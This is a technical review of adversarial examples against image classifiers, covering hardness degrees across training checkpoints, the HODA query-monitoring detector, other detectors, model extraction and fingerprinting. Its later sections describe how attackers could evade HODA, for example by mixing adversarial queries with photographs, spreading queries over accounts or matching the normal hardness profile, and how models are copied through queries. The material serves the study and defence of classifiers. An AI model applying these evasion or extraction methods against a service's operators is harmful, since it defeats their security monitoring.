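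### The hardness degree as transfer back through training

Sadeghzadeh and colleagues made every adversarial example on the last of their 100 checkpoints. An example with a hardness degree of h therefore transfers to each of the 99 − h checkpoints immediately before the last one, and all of them give it the same wrong label.

Only checkpoints 70 to 98 determine whether an example counts as hard, and these were probably very similar to one another. The learning rate, which scales each update to the network's parameters, had fallen from 0.1 to about 0.004 by epoch 70. The last 30 epochs contributed only about 3 percent of the learning rate summed over the whole run. Update size also depends on the gradients, so this share is not an exact measure of how much the network changed.

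Still, it affects which results need the most explaining. Many FGSM examples lose their wrong label across 30 similar checkpoints, which is surprising because their perturbations are several times larger than those of PGD examples. It is less surprising that a PGD example keeps its wrong label across checkpoints this similar.

### Experiments on transfer between checkpoints

In *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested whether adversarial examples transfer between checkpoints of a single training run. They trained a network on adversarial examples and saved the three checkpoints just before the one they wanted to attack. They made examples on each of these and tested them on the later checkpoint. For comparison, they also made examples on three networks trained the same way from different random starts.

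They measured transfer by comparing the number of errors and the size of the loss on the two networks. For the neighbouring checkpoints, every ratio was above 0.93 on both CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits. Transfer from the separately trained networks was weaker.

Perturbations also kept some of their strength over longer periods. Zheng and colleagues took a perturbation from one epoch, added one attack step at the next, and repeated this for ten epochs on CIFAR-10. The final perturbation raised the loss by the same amount as a 12-step attack on a single checkpoint, so much of the earlier steps' effect must have survived the changes to the network.

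These results apply only partly to the hardness experiment. Zheng and colleagues tested transfer from earlier checkpoints to later ones, whereas the hardness degree depends on transfer in the opposite direction. They also compared checkpoints at most three epochs apart. If 7 percent of the remaining examples failed with every three epochs of separation, only about half would still transfer across 29 epochs. That would be far too few to explain PGD's results, although the true failure rate may have been lower, especially with a small learning rate.

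Zheng and colleagues also trained their networks adversarially, unlike the classifier in the hardness experiment. Mądry and colleagues found that examples transferred less well between two networks trained on PGD examples than between two ordinary networks. Checkpoints of an ordinary network might therefore share more weaknesses than checkpoints of an adversarially trained one. However, Zheng and colleagues noted that parameters change drastically early in training and that perturbations from early epochs tend to be useless later, so their method periodically discards them and starts again.

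Miller and Vosoughi (2020), in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, separately trained two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, the same architecture and dataset as in the hardness experiment. They made adversarial examples on every third epoch of one network, across the whole of training, and tested them on every third epoch of the other. They used iterative FGSM with a perturbation limit of 0.05 and 20 steps of 0.005.

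Examples made between epochs 20 and 40 transferred well to almost every checkpoint of the other network. Later examples transferred less well, including to late checkpoints. Miller and Vosoughi then attacked fully trained networks of several architectures, using examples made on either the best intermediate checkpoint of a ResNet-18 or the fully trained version. The table gives each target's accuracy after the attack, so lower figures mean better transfer.

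| Target network | Examples from intermediate checkpoint | Examples from fully trained network |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2.2 | 22.4 |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.1 | 21.6 |
| GoogLeNet | 5.6 | 35.4 |

A fully trained network was thus a relatively poor source of transferable examples, and Sadeghzadeh and colleagues generated all their examples on a fully trained network. Still, the fully trained ResNet-18's examples reduced a separately trained copy's accuracy to 22 percent. Checkpoints from the same run should have more in common than two separately trained networks, so PGD examples plausibly transfer well to them. This is an inference, because Miller and Vosoughi did not test transfer from later to earlier checkpoints of the same run or require the wrong label to stay the same.

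They attributed the better transfer from intermediate checkpoints to gradients on the original images that were more similar between networks, and to a loss that curved less sharply around those images. A regression that used both factors and accounted for the source's architecture explained 68 percent of the variation in accuracy after the attack. The advantage of intermediate checkpoints disappeared in networks with effective adversarial training, which is another reason not to apply Zheng and colleagues' figures directly to an ordinary classifier.

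Sadeghzadeh and colleagues computed their FGSM steps at the end of training, when the loss was more curved than at the best intermediate checkpoint. A long straight step is a particularly poor approximation there, which may help explain the FGSM results. However, the curvature measurements do not show what labels the resulting examples get at earlier checkpoints.

### When networks learn the patterns

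The structural explanation holds only if the network learns the relevant patterns well before the end of training. A common account of why intermediate checkpoints are better sources would make this unlikely. On that account, networks learn robust features, which survive small perturbations, first and non-robust ones later. PGD perturbations at 8/255 exploit features that are not robust to changes of that size. If the network learned these features late, earlier checkpoints should respond to them only weakly.

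In *Going Further*, Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023) found evidence against this account. They trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 and made adversarial examples with 50 steps of an iterative attack, using a perturbation limit of 4/255. Examples from the fully trained network fooled ten other networks 56.1 percent of the time on average, compared with 70.2 percent for examples from epoch 54 of 150.

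They then trained source networks on two of the datasets that Ilyas and colleagues built, one containing mostly robust features and the other mostly non-robust ones. If networks learned non-robust features late, transfer from the second network should have kept improving as training continued. But transfer from both peaked around epochs 50 and 100 and then declined. In another test, they made adversarial examples on an ordinary network and used them to attack networks trained on either robust or non-robust features. Examples from the same epoch of the ordinary network's training transferred best to both.

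Gubri and colleagues concluded that checkpoints from the middle of training resemble both kinds of network more closely than the fully trained one does. They inferred this from transfer rates, without examining the features directly. Still, their results suggest that a network has learned useful non-robust patterns by about a third of the way through training, which is early enough to keep PGD examples below a hardness degree of 70.

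Transfer rose suddenly when Gubri and colleagues cut the learning rate tenfold, and moving the cut to a different epoch moved the peak. With a constant rate there was no peak. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues reduced their rate smoothly, so their run may not have had such a peak.

Some shared structure may appear early in training. BenShmuel (2022), in *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks*, trained two networks from independent random starts and measured the angle between their adversarial perturbations after each training step. The perturbations began to align after the first few steps, before either network's accuracy started to improve.

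This is good evidence that some of the structure comes from the data and early training, rather than from one network's final parameters. But directions that have begun to align may still be only weakly aligned. In 3,072 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.02, so a cosine of 0.1 would be clear alignment, but the PGD example above needed 36 percent of its effect to carry over. Early alignment could help a wrong label settle in the first few epochs, but probably only if it grew much stronger by then.

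### Weighing the explanations for Carlini-Wagner, PGD and AutoAttack

The size explanation fits the Carlini-Wagner attack least well. The strongest argument for it is that the shortened search may have left the perturbations unnecessarily large, but even then they are unlikely to have been larger than PGD's on average.

Depth explains these examples much better, since even small changes in the network can reverse a near-tie between two classes. This explanation is weaker if an unfinished search overshot the boundary, which may have happened on some images.

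The explanation could also be structural, because small perturbations may be more likely to exploit peculiarities of one network. Crawford and colleagues tested PGD examples at 1/255, about as small as full Carlini-Wagner perturbations, and most had almost no effect on other copies of the network. But those examples were probably shallow as well, so the result doesn't separate structure from depth. Depth is the simpler explanation, because it follows directly from what the Carlini-Wagner attack minimises.

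Size might explain the difference between PGD and FGSM, since PGD's perturbation limit is less than a third of FGSM's, but it cannot explain why the Carlini-Wagner perturbations, which are smaller still, settle later. Depth is probably enough to explain why almost no PGD examples have degrees above 70, since the network changes little over the last 30 epochs and the examples have more than enough margin to withstand those changes. This also fits Baldock and colleagues' finding that natural images with large margins tend to have low prediction depth.

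Depth is a less convincing explanation for wrong labels that settle in the first few epochs. Patterns learned early would explain those labels better. Evidence from Gubri and colleagues and from BenShmuel makes this plausible, although neither measured hardness degrees.

AutoAttack adds little independent evidence, because its examples were in effect PGD examples and the same explanations apply.

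### Why FGSM remains difficult to explain

FGSM best supports the size explanation, because its perturbations were the largest and its examples settled late. The explanation is also plausible because changes in the network's weights should have a larger effect on a larger perturbation, making its score vary more between checkpoints.

The linear example shows that size alone does not explain why FGSM examples would be less stable. Suppose each of the 100 weights differs by 0.02, with a random sign, at an earlier checkpoint. This typically changes a perturbation's effect by 0.02 for the FGSM-like step and 0.006 for the PGD-like step. FGSM's score varies about three times as much, but its example is eight times as deep. Size would make FGSM examples less stable only if their depth failed to grow with the step, which can happen when the loss is strongly curved.

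FGSM examples might also be shallow because they end up between two wrong classes, with neither far ahead. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss pushes the rival logits up in proportion to their probabilities. If the original image has probabilities of 0.97 for the true class and 0.01 each for "cat", "frog" and "ship", FGSM gives the three rivals equal weight because it computes its gradient at that image. It may move the image a long way from its true class without clearly favoring any wrong class.

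PGD recomputes the gradient after each step. Once "cat" is ahead of the other two wrong classes by 2 logits and the true class has a negligible probability, "cat" gets 79 percent of the weight. The next step tends to increase its lead, so PGD turns a small preference for one wrong class into a large one.

This mechanism would reconcile FGSM's late settling with its good transfer, since transfer tests count any wrong label as a success. Kurakin and colleagues tested transfer among four ImageNet networks: two copies of Inception v3, a variant with a different activation function, and Inception v4. FGSM examples transferred best and those from an iterative targeted attack worst. The mechanism follows from the loss function, but whether it affects many images is a guess.

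One could test this with the predictions that Sadeghzadeh and colleagues used to compute the hardness degrees, by checking which label the last disagreeing checkpoint gave each late-settling FGSM example. If it was usually another wrong class, FGSM's examples were probably shallow because several wrong classes were close together. If it was usually the true class, curvature is the more likely cause. In either case, depth could explain the difference between FGSM and PGD only if these FGSM examples had smaller margins than PGD's at the final checkpoint.

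## Detecting users who send adversarial queries

The operator of an online classifier can compute a hardness degree for every query. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues used this idea to build a detector called the Hardness-Oriented Detection Approach (HODA). They designed it to find users who copy a model by training on its answers, but also tested it on users who send adversarial examples. HODA compares difficulty profiles, so the differences between the four attacks affect which of these users it flags.

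### How HODA monitors a user

The operator saves checkpoints while training the classifier. When a query arrives, HODA runs it through all of them, computes its hardness degree and adds one to the matching bin of that user's histogram. After a set number of queries, such as 100, it compares the user's histogram H_u with a normal histogram H_n, the profile of natural images like those the classifier was trained on. The comparison uses the Pearson distance:

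distance = 1 − cov(H_u, H_n) / (σ_u × σ_n)

Here cov is the covariance of the bin heights and σ is their standard deviation, so the fraction is the correlation between the two histograms. The distance is 0 for histograms of the same shape, 1 for uncorrelated ones and 2 for perfectly negatively correlated ones.

HODA flags a user whose distance exceeds a threshold. To set it, Sadeghzadeh and colleagues drew 40,000 random sequences from 40 percent of the test images. They averaged the sequences' histograms to get the normal histogram, then set the threshold to the largest distance between the normal histogram and that of any single sequence. They used the remaining 60 percent of the images to simulate honest users. Setting the threshold requires no attack data, so the operator does not need to know which attacks to expect.

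The Pearson distance does not depend on the order of the bins, so it cannot distinguish queries that settled slightly later than normal from queries that settled much later. Adding a constant to every bin does not change the distance either. If an attack's examples were spread evenly over all the bins, mixing them with ordinary photographs would leave the expected shape of the histogram unchanged, and HODA could detect the mixture only through random variation.

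### Detection rates on CIFAR-100

The following table gives the percentage of adversarial users that HODA flagged on CIFAR-100 after 100 queries.

| Adversarial share of queries | Checkpoints | FGSM | Carlini-Wagner | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 11 | 100 | 100 | 5.86 | 20.42 |
| All | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | 97.4 | 99.1 |
| Half | 100 | 74.6 | 98.8 | 11.2 | 13.7 |

With 11 checkpoints, HODA missed most users who sent only PGD or AutoAttack examples. When it waited for 500 queries, it flagged every user for all four attacks. Using all 100 checkpoints mostly fixed the problem without the wait.

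The detection rate can be low even when the histograms differ, because the threshold is the most extreme distance among 40,000 normal sequences. This threshold keeps false alarms very rare but misses many attackers. With 100 checkpoints and 100 queries, HODA flagged only 0.01 percent of honest users on CIFAR-100. Lowering the threshold would flag more PGD users but also raise more false alarms.

The extra checkpoints may help because 11 checkpoints, about ten epochs apart, miss many brief changes of label. Suppose a photograph keeps one label from epoch 20 onwards, except at epoch 75. The full set of checkpoints gives it a degree of 76. A set that includes epochs 69 and 79 but nothing between them misses the change, so the photograph appears to settle early. If many natural CIFAR-100 images briefly change label like this and few PGD examples do, the smaller set makes the two profiles look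 more alike than they are. This explanation is a guess, but the operator could check it by computing the degrees of the same photographs with each set of checkpoints.

### The reverse order on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, HODA with 100 checkpoints flagged every user who sent only adversarial examples. Detection varied by attack when users mixed adversarial examples with ordinary photographs, as the table shows for sequences of 500 queries.

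| Adversarial share of queries | Checkpoints | FGSM | Carlini-Wagner | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 11 | 57.24 | 63.99 | 90.18 | 99.28 |
| A quarter | 100 | 83.3 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.5 |
| A tenth | 100 | 0.12 | 0.89 | 15.35 | 31.1 |

PGD and AutoAttack, which were hard to detect on CIFAR-100, were now the easiest to detect. The exception is the middle row, where Carlini-Wagner was just as easy to detect and only FGSM was harder.

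AutoAttack's rate in the last row is twice PGD's, even though its examples were effectively PGD examples. Evidently, small differences between profiles can have a large effect when most users are close to the threshold.

The shape of each dataset's normal histogram probably explains the reversal. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues found that a large fraction of CIFAR-10 test images settle early. For MobileNet, one of their networks, 41 percent settled in the first ten epochs and 7 percent in the last ten. CIFAR-100 has more images that settle late, so its histogram has a less dominant early peak.

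An invented example with five equal training periods shows how this could reverse the order. The normal histogram is either peaked (55, 20, 10, 7 and 8 percent) or flatter (15, 25, 25, 20 and 15 percent). One attack's examples settle fairly early (10, 60, 25, 5 and 0 percent) and another's settle late (5, 10, 15, 25 and 45 percent). Ignoring random variation, the Pearson distances are as follows.

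| User's queries | Peaked normal histogram | Flatter normal histogram |
|---|---|---|
| All from the early-settling attack | 0.98 | 0.23 |
| All from the late-settling attack | 1.66 | 1.40 |
| A quarter from the early-settling attack | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| A quarter from the late-settling attack | 0.03 | 0.48 |

With the peaked histogram, the correlation depends mostly on the first bin, which stays tall while most queries are photographs. If a quarter of the queries are late-settling examples, they only fill in the low bins at the other end. Early-settling examples change the shape more because they add a second peak beside the first. With the flatter histogram, late-settling examples raise a bin that should be low, whereas early-settling ones mostly raise bins that should be high.

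The thresholds give some support to this account. With 100 checkpoints and 100 queries, the threshold was 0.164 on CIFAR-10 and 0.660 on CIFAR-100. When a histogram's bins have similar heights, random variation in 100 queries can easily change their order, so even honest users end up far from the average. With 500 queries, the variation is smaller, and the thresholds fell to 0.022 on CIFAR-10 and 0.144 on CIFAR-100.

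Still, the explanation is an inference from the published rates and the general shape of the histograms. Calculating the expected distance for each attack and mixture directly from the saved hardness degrees would test it.

### Detectors that judge one input at a time

Many detectors examine each input separately, so they can stop the first adversarial example instead of waiting for 100 queries. But their false alarms accumulate. If a detector flags 5 percent of natural images, an honest user who sends 100 photographs has a 99.4 percent chance of triggering it at least once.

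Recent comparisons suggest that no attack is consistently hard for single-input detectors to catch. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) compared detectors on CIFAR-10 by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random adversarial example as more suspicious than a random natural image, where 50 percent is chance. *Pulling Back the Curtain* (Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper, 2025) used the F1 score, which combines the share of adversarial examples detected with the share of alarms that are correct. Flagging every input would score 66.7 if half were adversarial.

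Both studies included deep k-nearest neighbours, which compares an input's internal representations with those of stored natural images. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) provides a third set of results. Its detector repeatedly makes small random changes to the classifier's parameters and records how the loss on each input changes. An input is suspicious if its loss does not rise and fall with the losses of trusted images. Like HODA, this method compares an input's behaviour across slightly different versions of one network.

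| Detector | Source | Measure | FGSM | Carlini-Wagner | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep k-nearest neighbours | Yun and colleagues | AUC | 61.6 | 61.5 | 51.2 | 52.1 |
| Hu and colleagues' detector (2019) | Yun and colleagues | AUC | 84.5 | 91.0 | 58.6 | 53.6 |
| BEYOND (2024) | Yun and colleagues | AUC | 98.9 | 99.2 | 99.3 | 99.2 |
| Deep k-nearest neighbours | Mizrahi and colleagues | F1 | 72.8 | 80.7 | 86.4 | 78.7 |
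| Feature squeezing | Mizrahi and colleagues | F1 | 84.4 | 70.5 | 90.9 | 69.0 |
| U-CAN with nearest neighbours | Mizrahi and colleagues | F1 | 76.9 | 86.6 | 91.7 | 83.6 |
| Functional attribution | *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* | AUC | 88.0 | not tested | 98.2 | 97.2 |

BEYOND compares an image with altered copies of itself using a separate, pretrained network. U-CAN, proposed by Mizrahi and colleagues, adds small networks to the classifier's layers to separate the classes more clearly. Mizrahi and colleagues average their figures over three datasets and three architectures, with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

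The first two rows resemble HODA's results on CIFAR-100, with detection of PGD and AutoAttack close to chance. But FGSM was the hardest attack for functional attribution and U-CAN to detect, and BEYOND performed almost equally well on all four attacks. The Fourier-based detector that Lorenz and colleagues tested mainly missed Carlini-Wagner examples.

PGD was the hardest attack for deep k-nearest neighbours in the first study and the easiest in the second. The attack settings may partly explain this reversal. Yun and colleagues gave FGSM a limit of 0.05 and PGD only 0.02, while Mizrahi and colleagues gave both the same limit. When Mizrahi and colleagues doubled that limit to 16/255, the detector's F1 score on FGSM rose from 72.8 to 77.8, but its score on PGD hardly changed. The two studies also used different networks, which may also have contributed to the reversal.

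Averages can also hide large differences between networks. Feature squeezing, which checks whether simplifying an image changes the prediction, looks weak on Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack in the table. On the ImageNet subset, however, its F1 scores on these attacks were 13.2 and 10.2 with VGG-16, but 98.9 on both with a vision transformer. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-50, its weakest result was on FGSM.

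Yun and colleagues also measured what each part of their own detector contributes. One of its two scores, logit-layer testing, measures how much the prediction changes when the detector slightly transforms the image. It multiplies that change by the entropy of the output probabilities, which is low when the classifier is confident. Without the entropy term, the score's AUC fell from 98.6 to 59.4 percent on PGD and from 99.6 to 57.1 percent on AutoAttack, but stayed at 97.5 percent on FGSM. The score therefore depends on the classifier's confidence to distinguish PGD examples from natural images, but not to distinguish FGSM examples. The AUC alone does not show whether the entropy of PGD examples was unusually low, which would support the view that they lie deep past the decision boundary, or unusually high, which would count against it.

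In several 2026 papers, detectors perform similarly on AutoAttack and PGD. *Learning to Verify* (2026) reports similar detection rates under PGD, APGD and AutoAttack on three datasets. In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026), a detector trained only on PGD examples also worked on other attacks, and did best on AutoAttack in most configurations.

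Other recent papers report no attack that was especially hard to detect. *NeuroTrace* (2026), which represents the classifier's processing of each input as a graph, scored above 96 percent on every CIFAR-10 attack when its training and test examples came from the same attack. In *AdvScan*, Paul and Zuzak (2026) measured the power a microcontroller consumed while running a small classifier. Across 318,400 natural and adversarial test inputs, their detector missed 40 adversarial examples from FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner and raised no false alarms. They did not test AutoAttack.

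These results mostly concern attackers who ignore the detector. When Yun and colleagues ran a version of PGD that also tried to lower their detector's score, only 21 to 23 percent of inputs were either labelled correctly by the classifier or flagged by the detector, which was set to flag 5 percent of natural images.

### What HODA requires

HODA needs checkpoints from the classifier's training run, which many operators will not have kept. An operator who fine-tunes a pretrained network can save checkpoints during fine-tuning, and Sadeghzadeh and colleagues found that these were enough to detect model copying on two datasets. Every query must pass through 5, 11 or 100 networks instead of one. The networks can run in parallel, so the user need not wait longer, but the amount of computation rises in proportion to the number of networks. HODA needs little storage per user because it keeps only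 the bin counts, not the queries.

HODA also needs to know which queries come from the same user. An attacker can spread queries over many accounts so that none sends enough for HODA to make its comparison. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues point out that copying a model with 50,000 queries would then take about 500 accounts, each with its own email address or phone number. This requirement is less of a deterrent to someone who needs only a few successful adversarial examples, since one account may be enough.

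Users can also avoid detection by mixing adversarial examples with ordinary photographs. With 100 checkpoints, HODA flagged at most 0.2 percent of users when 10 of their 100 queries were adversarial, regardless of the attack or dataset.

Honest users may also send photographs that differ from the operator's own. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues simulated users who queried the CIFAR-10 classifier with pictures from STL-10, a collection with nearly the same classes. With 11 checkpoints and 100 queries, HODA flagged 5.27 percent of these users, compared with 0.02 percent of users who sent CIFAR-10 photographs. Raising the threshold from 0.154 to 0.25 removed almost all of these false alarms and hardly affected the detection of model copying. It could reduce detection more for adversarial users who mix photographs into their queries, because their distances from the normal histogram can be small.

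An attacker who knew about HODA could try to choose adversarial examples whose degrees match the normal histogram. Without access to the operator's checkpoints, the attacker would have to estimate those degrees, and could do so by training a similar network and using its checkpoints. For natural CIFAR-100 images, the degrees from different networks had correlations of about 0.69 to 0.71, so such estimates would be informative but rough. They may be less accurate for adversarial examples, whose degrees depend on how well they transfer to earlier versions of the network under attack.

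## What adversarial queries reveal about a model

People send adversarial examples to a classifier to test its robustness, to copy it, or to find out whether someone else has copied it. What they learn depends largely on how far past the decision boundary each example lies.

Suppose a tester draws a straight line from a photograph of a dog to a point that the classifier labels "cat", and knows that the label changes exactly once along the way. A query at the midpoint halves the stretch that could contain the boundary, and ten queries chosen this way narrow it to about a thousandth of the line. A query near the far end will almost certainly return "cat", so it rules out very little. The midpoint query yields one bit of information if both labels are equally likely, whereas a query whose answer the tester expects with 99 percent confidence yields 0.08 bits on average.

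An input near the boundary helps a tester locate the boundary, while an input deep in the wrong class shows that the model mislabels a region within the size limit, but not how close to the original image that region begins.

### Robustness testing

If PGD succeeds on an image at 8/255, the classifier is not robust on that image at 8/255, but a much smaller perturbation might also have worked. The tester can repeat the attack at 4/255, then at 2/255 or 6/255, and then at the odd value that halves the remaining range. These three runs find the smallest successful limit to within 1/255, if PGD succeeds whenever success is possible.

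The Carlini-Wagner attack estimates, in one search, the smallest L2 perturbation that changes the classifier's prediction. If it finds a perturbation of 0.21, the classifier is not robust on that image at any L2 limit of 0.21 or more. Running the attack on 1,000 images estimates accuracy at every L2 limit, whereas a PGD run estimates it at only one L-infinity limit. Neither attack can prove robustness, because a better search might find a smaller perturbation, and implementations differ in how close they get to the smallest one.

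Depth also matters when a company reuses a set of adversarial examples to test each update to its classifier. If the set consists of shallow Carlini-Wagner examples, many may return to their correct labels after a minor update, and the company might believe the classifier has become more robust when the boundary has barely moved. PGD examples are less misleading because they are deeper. Running the attack again on the updated classifier avoids the problem.

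### Copying a model

In model extraction, an attacker trains a surrogate on a target classifier's responses to queries. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues measure the surrogate's accuracy (how often it gives the true label) and its fidelity (how often it gives the same label as the target). An attacker needs accuracy to get a free substitute for a paid service, and fidelity, especially around the decision boundaries, to make adversarial examples that transfer to the target.

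*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes extraction as systematic probing of the target's decision boundaries, with earlier answers guiding later queries. Jacobian-based dataset augmentation (JBDA), which Nicolas Papernot and colleagues introduced, fits this description well. The attacker starts with a few real images, trains a surrogate on the target's labels for them, and moves each image by an FGSM step computed on the surrogate. The attacker then has the target label the altered images, trains the surrogate on the larger set, and repeats the cycle. The usual step is 25.5/255, or 0.1, the same as FGSM's epsilon in the hardness experiment.

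Repeated steps of this kind can become redundant. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) illustrated this with a small network on two-dimensional data, where the altered points began to overlap after the first step if the surrogate changed little between rounds. The paper's variant, which Sadeghzadeh and colleagues call JBRAND, takes several smaller steps toward randomly chosen classes to spread the queries out more.

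Sadeghzadeh and colleagues compared both methods with Knockoff Nets, an attack that uses ordinary photographs from a public dataset as queries. Each attacker sent 50,000 queries to a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 94.36 percent accurate. The table gives the surrogates' accuracy in percent. Tiny ImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Queries | Target returns all probabilities | Target returns only the label |
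|---|---|---|
| JBDA | 41.00 | 34.57 |
| JBRAND | 43.33 | 34.35 |
| Photographs from CIFAR-100 | 79.86 | 66.88 |
| Photographs from Tiny ImageNet | 78.86 | 71.29 |

Fidelity was within two percentage points of accuracy in every case, so the adversarial queries did poorly even on fidelity, which they were meant to improve, at least for ordinary test photographs.

A lack of variety in the queries probably explains much of the gap. JBDA and JBRAND began with 500 CIFAR-10 photographs, so each photograph produced about 100 of the 50,000 queries, whereas Knockoff Nets sent a different photograph nearly every time. In *Defense Against Model Stealing Based on Account-Aware Distribution Discrepancy*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a surrogate on a target's outputs for 500 CIFAR-10 photographs, and it reached 35.77 percent accuracy. The two studies trained their networks differently, but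 the comparison suggests that tens of thousands of adversarial queries added only a few points to what the original photographs provided. When Mei and colleagues instead added natural photographs from other classes, accuracy rose to 87.09 percent.

More adversarial queries do not seem to help much either. *RADEP* (Chakraborty, Ahamed and colleagues, 2025) gave a random-target version of JBDA 1,000 starting photographs, 100,000 queries and access to full probabilities, and the resulting surrogate reached 43.97 percent on CIFAR-10.

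Mei and colleagues attribute the low accuracy of JBDA-type attacks to their aim of approximating decision boundaries rather than reproducing the target's behaviour in general. Results from Juuti and colleagues support this. Juuti's team attacked a classifier of 43 kinds of traffic sign with about 110,000 queries and varied how they generated the queries. Agreement measures, from 0 to 1, how well the surrogate matched the target on test photographs. Targeted transfer is the percentage of adversarial examples made on the surrogate that the target gave the intended wrong label.

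| Method of altering the images | Agreement | Targeted transfer |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM steps, no target class | 0.396 | 59.3 |
| Several smaller steps toward random classes | 0.508 | 76.3 |
| Random changes of colour | 0.639 | 9.5 |

On photographs, querying the target with random colour changes produced the copy that best matched its behaviour, but attacks built on that copy were by far the least effective against the target. On handwritten digits, adversarial queries did better than random colour changes on both measures, perhaps because the digits vary so little in colour and lighting.

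Synthetic queries can produce accurate copies of a model if the attacker optimises them for that purpose. Mei and colleagues report that an attack called DFME, which generates images on which the surrogate and the target disagree, produced CIFAR-10 surrogates with 91.12 percent accuracy. Such attacks need no real photographs but can require millions of queries.

### Whether hard inputs are more informative

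Sadeghzadeh and colleagues divided the test photographs into ten groups by hardness degree and measured each surrogate's fidelity on each group. All the surrogates agreed with the target less on harder photographs, and much less on photographs that the target misclassified. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues inferred that the target's answers to hard inputs contain more information about it than its answers to easy ones.

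An attacker learns nothing from an answer that the surrogate already predicts with certainty, but a surprising answer helps with copying only if it also improves the surrogate's predictions for other inputs. The CIFAR-10 classifier was right on more than 99 percent of photographs with degrees below 30 and on fewer than 55 percent of those with degrees of 90 or more. Many of its answers to the hardest photographs are therefore mistakes, and some would probably change if its owner retrained it from a different random start. Learning one of these answers may make the surrogate match the classifier on that photograph without improving its predictions for any others.

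JBDA and JBRAND performed poorly even though most of their queries had medium or high hardness degrees. Knockoff Nets worked well, and most of the photographs it sent were also of medium or high hardness, with very few settling early on the target. The comparison is therefore weak evidence for or against the inference. A fairer test would train one surrogate on easy photographs and another on the same number of hard ones from the same dataset. The fidelity measurements cannot replace that test, because they concern inputs that the surrogates saw only after training.

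### Shallow and deep queries compared

In *CloudLeak*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2020) compared shallow and deep adversarial queries more directly. They copied image classifiers on commercial services using random photographs, PGD examples or Carlini-Wagner examples. They made the adversarial examples on a surrogate, a pretrained network that needed only fine-tuning, and started from new photographs in each round. The table gives accuracy in percent at the largest number of queries.

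| Target | Queries | Random photographs | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | Target's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs (Microsoft) | 2,150 | 70.03 | 72.20 | 74.94 | 77.93 |
| Flowers (Microsoft) | 2,550 | 79.22 | 83.24 | 89.20 | 90.69 |
| Offensive images (Clarifai) | 1,500 | 76.10 | 78.50 | 89.70 | 92.10 |
| Facial emotions (Face++) | 2,000 | 58.10 | 62.00 | 71.19 | 72.10 |

Carlini-Wagner queries also beat PGD queries for every target at both of the smaller query counts. Adversarial queries can evidently help when they start from varied photographs, so JBDA's small starting set seems to be a larger problem than its use of adversarial steps.

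Yu and colleagues attribute the advantage to the adversarial queries being near the decision boundary. They note that slightly more than p points on the boundary are enough to determine a linear classifier with p inputs, while it would take many more random points. This argument is strongest when the target returns only labels. If a two-class linear classifier returns probabilities, the logarithm of their ratio is a linear function of the input, so almost any p + 1 points determine the classifier, whether or not they are near the boundary.

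The advantage may also come from the smaller size of Carlini-Wagner perturbations, which keeps the altered photographs closer to the natural images the surrogate must eventually classify. Yu and colleagues note that large perturbations can pollute the surrogate's training set. Stopping PGD as soon as the surrogate's label changes would help separate the explanations, because it would produce fairly shallow examples whose perturbations are still larger than necessary.

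The choice of queries also affects how easily an attack is detected. PRADA, a detector proposed by Juuti and colleagues, measures how far each new query is from a user's earlier ones and flags the user when these distances stop following a normal distribution. It works well on JBDA and JBRAND, whose queries stay close to the starting photographs. After 500 queries to Sadeghzadeh and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier, PRADA flagged 96.5 percent of simulated JBDA users and every JBRAND user, but at most 1.9 percent of users who sent natural photographs from other datasets. HODA flagged all four kinds of user every time after only 100 queries.

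Mei and colleagues also found PRADA ineffective against natural photographs. Its AUC for separating CIFAR-10 queries from CIFAR-100 queries was 41.8 percent, which is worse than chance. *D-ADD* (2025) attributes such failures to PRADA's assumption that a malicious user's queries come from several distributions that are far apart.

In Yu and colleagues' tests on the flower classifier, PRADA detected PGD queries sooner than Carlini-Wagner queries. At one threshold, it detected the attacks after 110 PGD queries and 340 Carlini-Wagner queries, and at a slightly lower threshold it missed the Carlini-Wagner queries. On the traffic-sign classifier, it detected both after 110 queries or missed both, depending on the threshold.

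### Fingerprinting a model

The owner of a classifier can use adversarial examples to test whether someone else's classifier is a copy. The owner records the labels that the original gives to a set of these examples, called a fingerprint, and sends the same examples to the suspect. If enough of the labels match, the suspect is probably a copy. A good fingerprint must still match a copy after changes that a thief might make, such as fine-tuning or compressing the network, but must not match independently trained networks.

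Cao, Jia and Gong (2019), in *IPGuard*, chose inputs near the decision boundary but not on it. Their method picks two classes, i and j, starts from an image that the classifier assigns to i, and minimises

max(0, z_i − z_j + k) + max(0, max_{t≠i,j} z_t − z_i)

The first term is zero once the logit of class j exceeds that of class i by at least k. The second is zero if no other class has a higher logit than i. The search stops when both are zero, which leaves j with the highest logit, i with the second highest, and a margin of about k between them. The parameter k therefore controls depth, as κ does in the Carlini-Wagner attack. Because IPGuard does not try to keep the perturbation small, it took only about 76 seconds to find one point on an ImageNet classifier, compared with about 20 minutes for Carlini-Wagner.

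A simple model shows why a moderate depth works best. Suppose the margin on each fingerprint input changes by a normally distributed amount from one network to another, with a standard deviation of 1 for a modified copy and 5 for an unrelated network. If we consider only the two leading classes, the expected percentages of matching labels are as follows:

| Margin on the original | Modified copy | Unrelated network | Difference |
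|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 2 | 98 | 66 | 32 |
| 10 | 100 | 98 | 2 |

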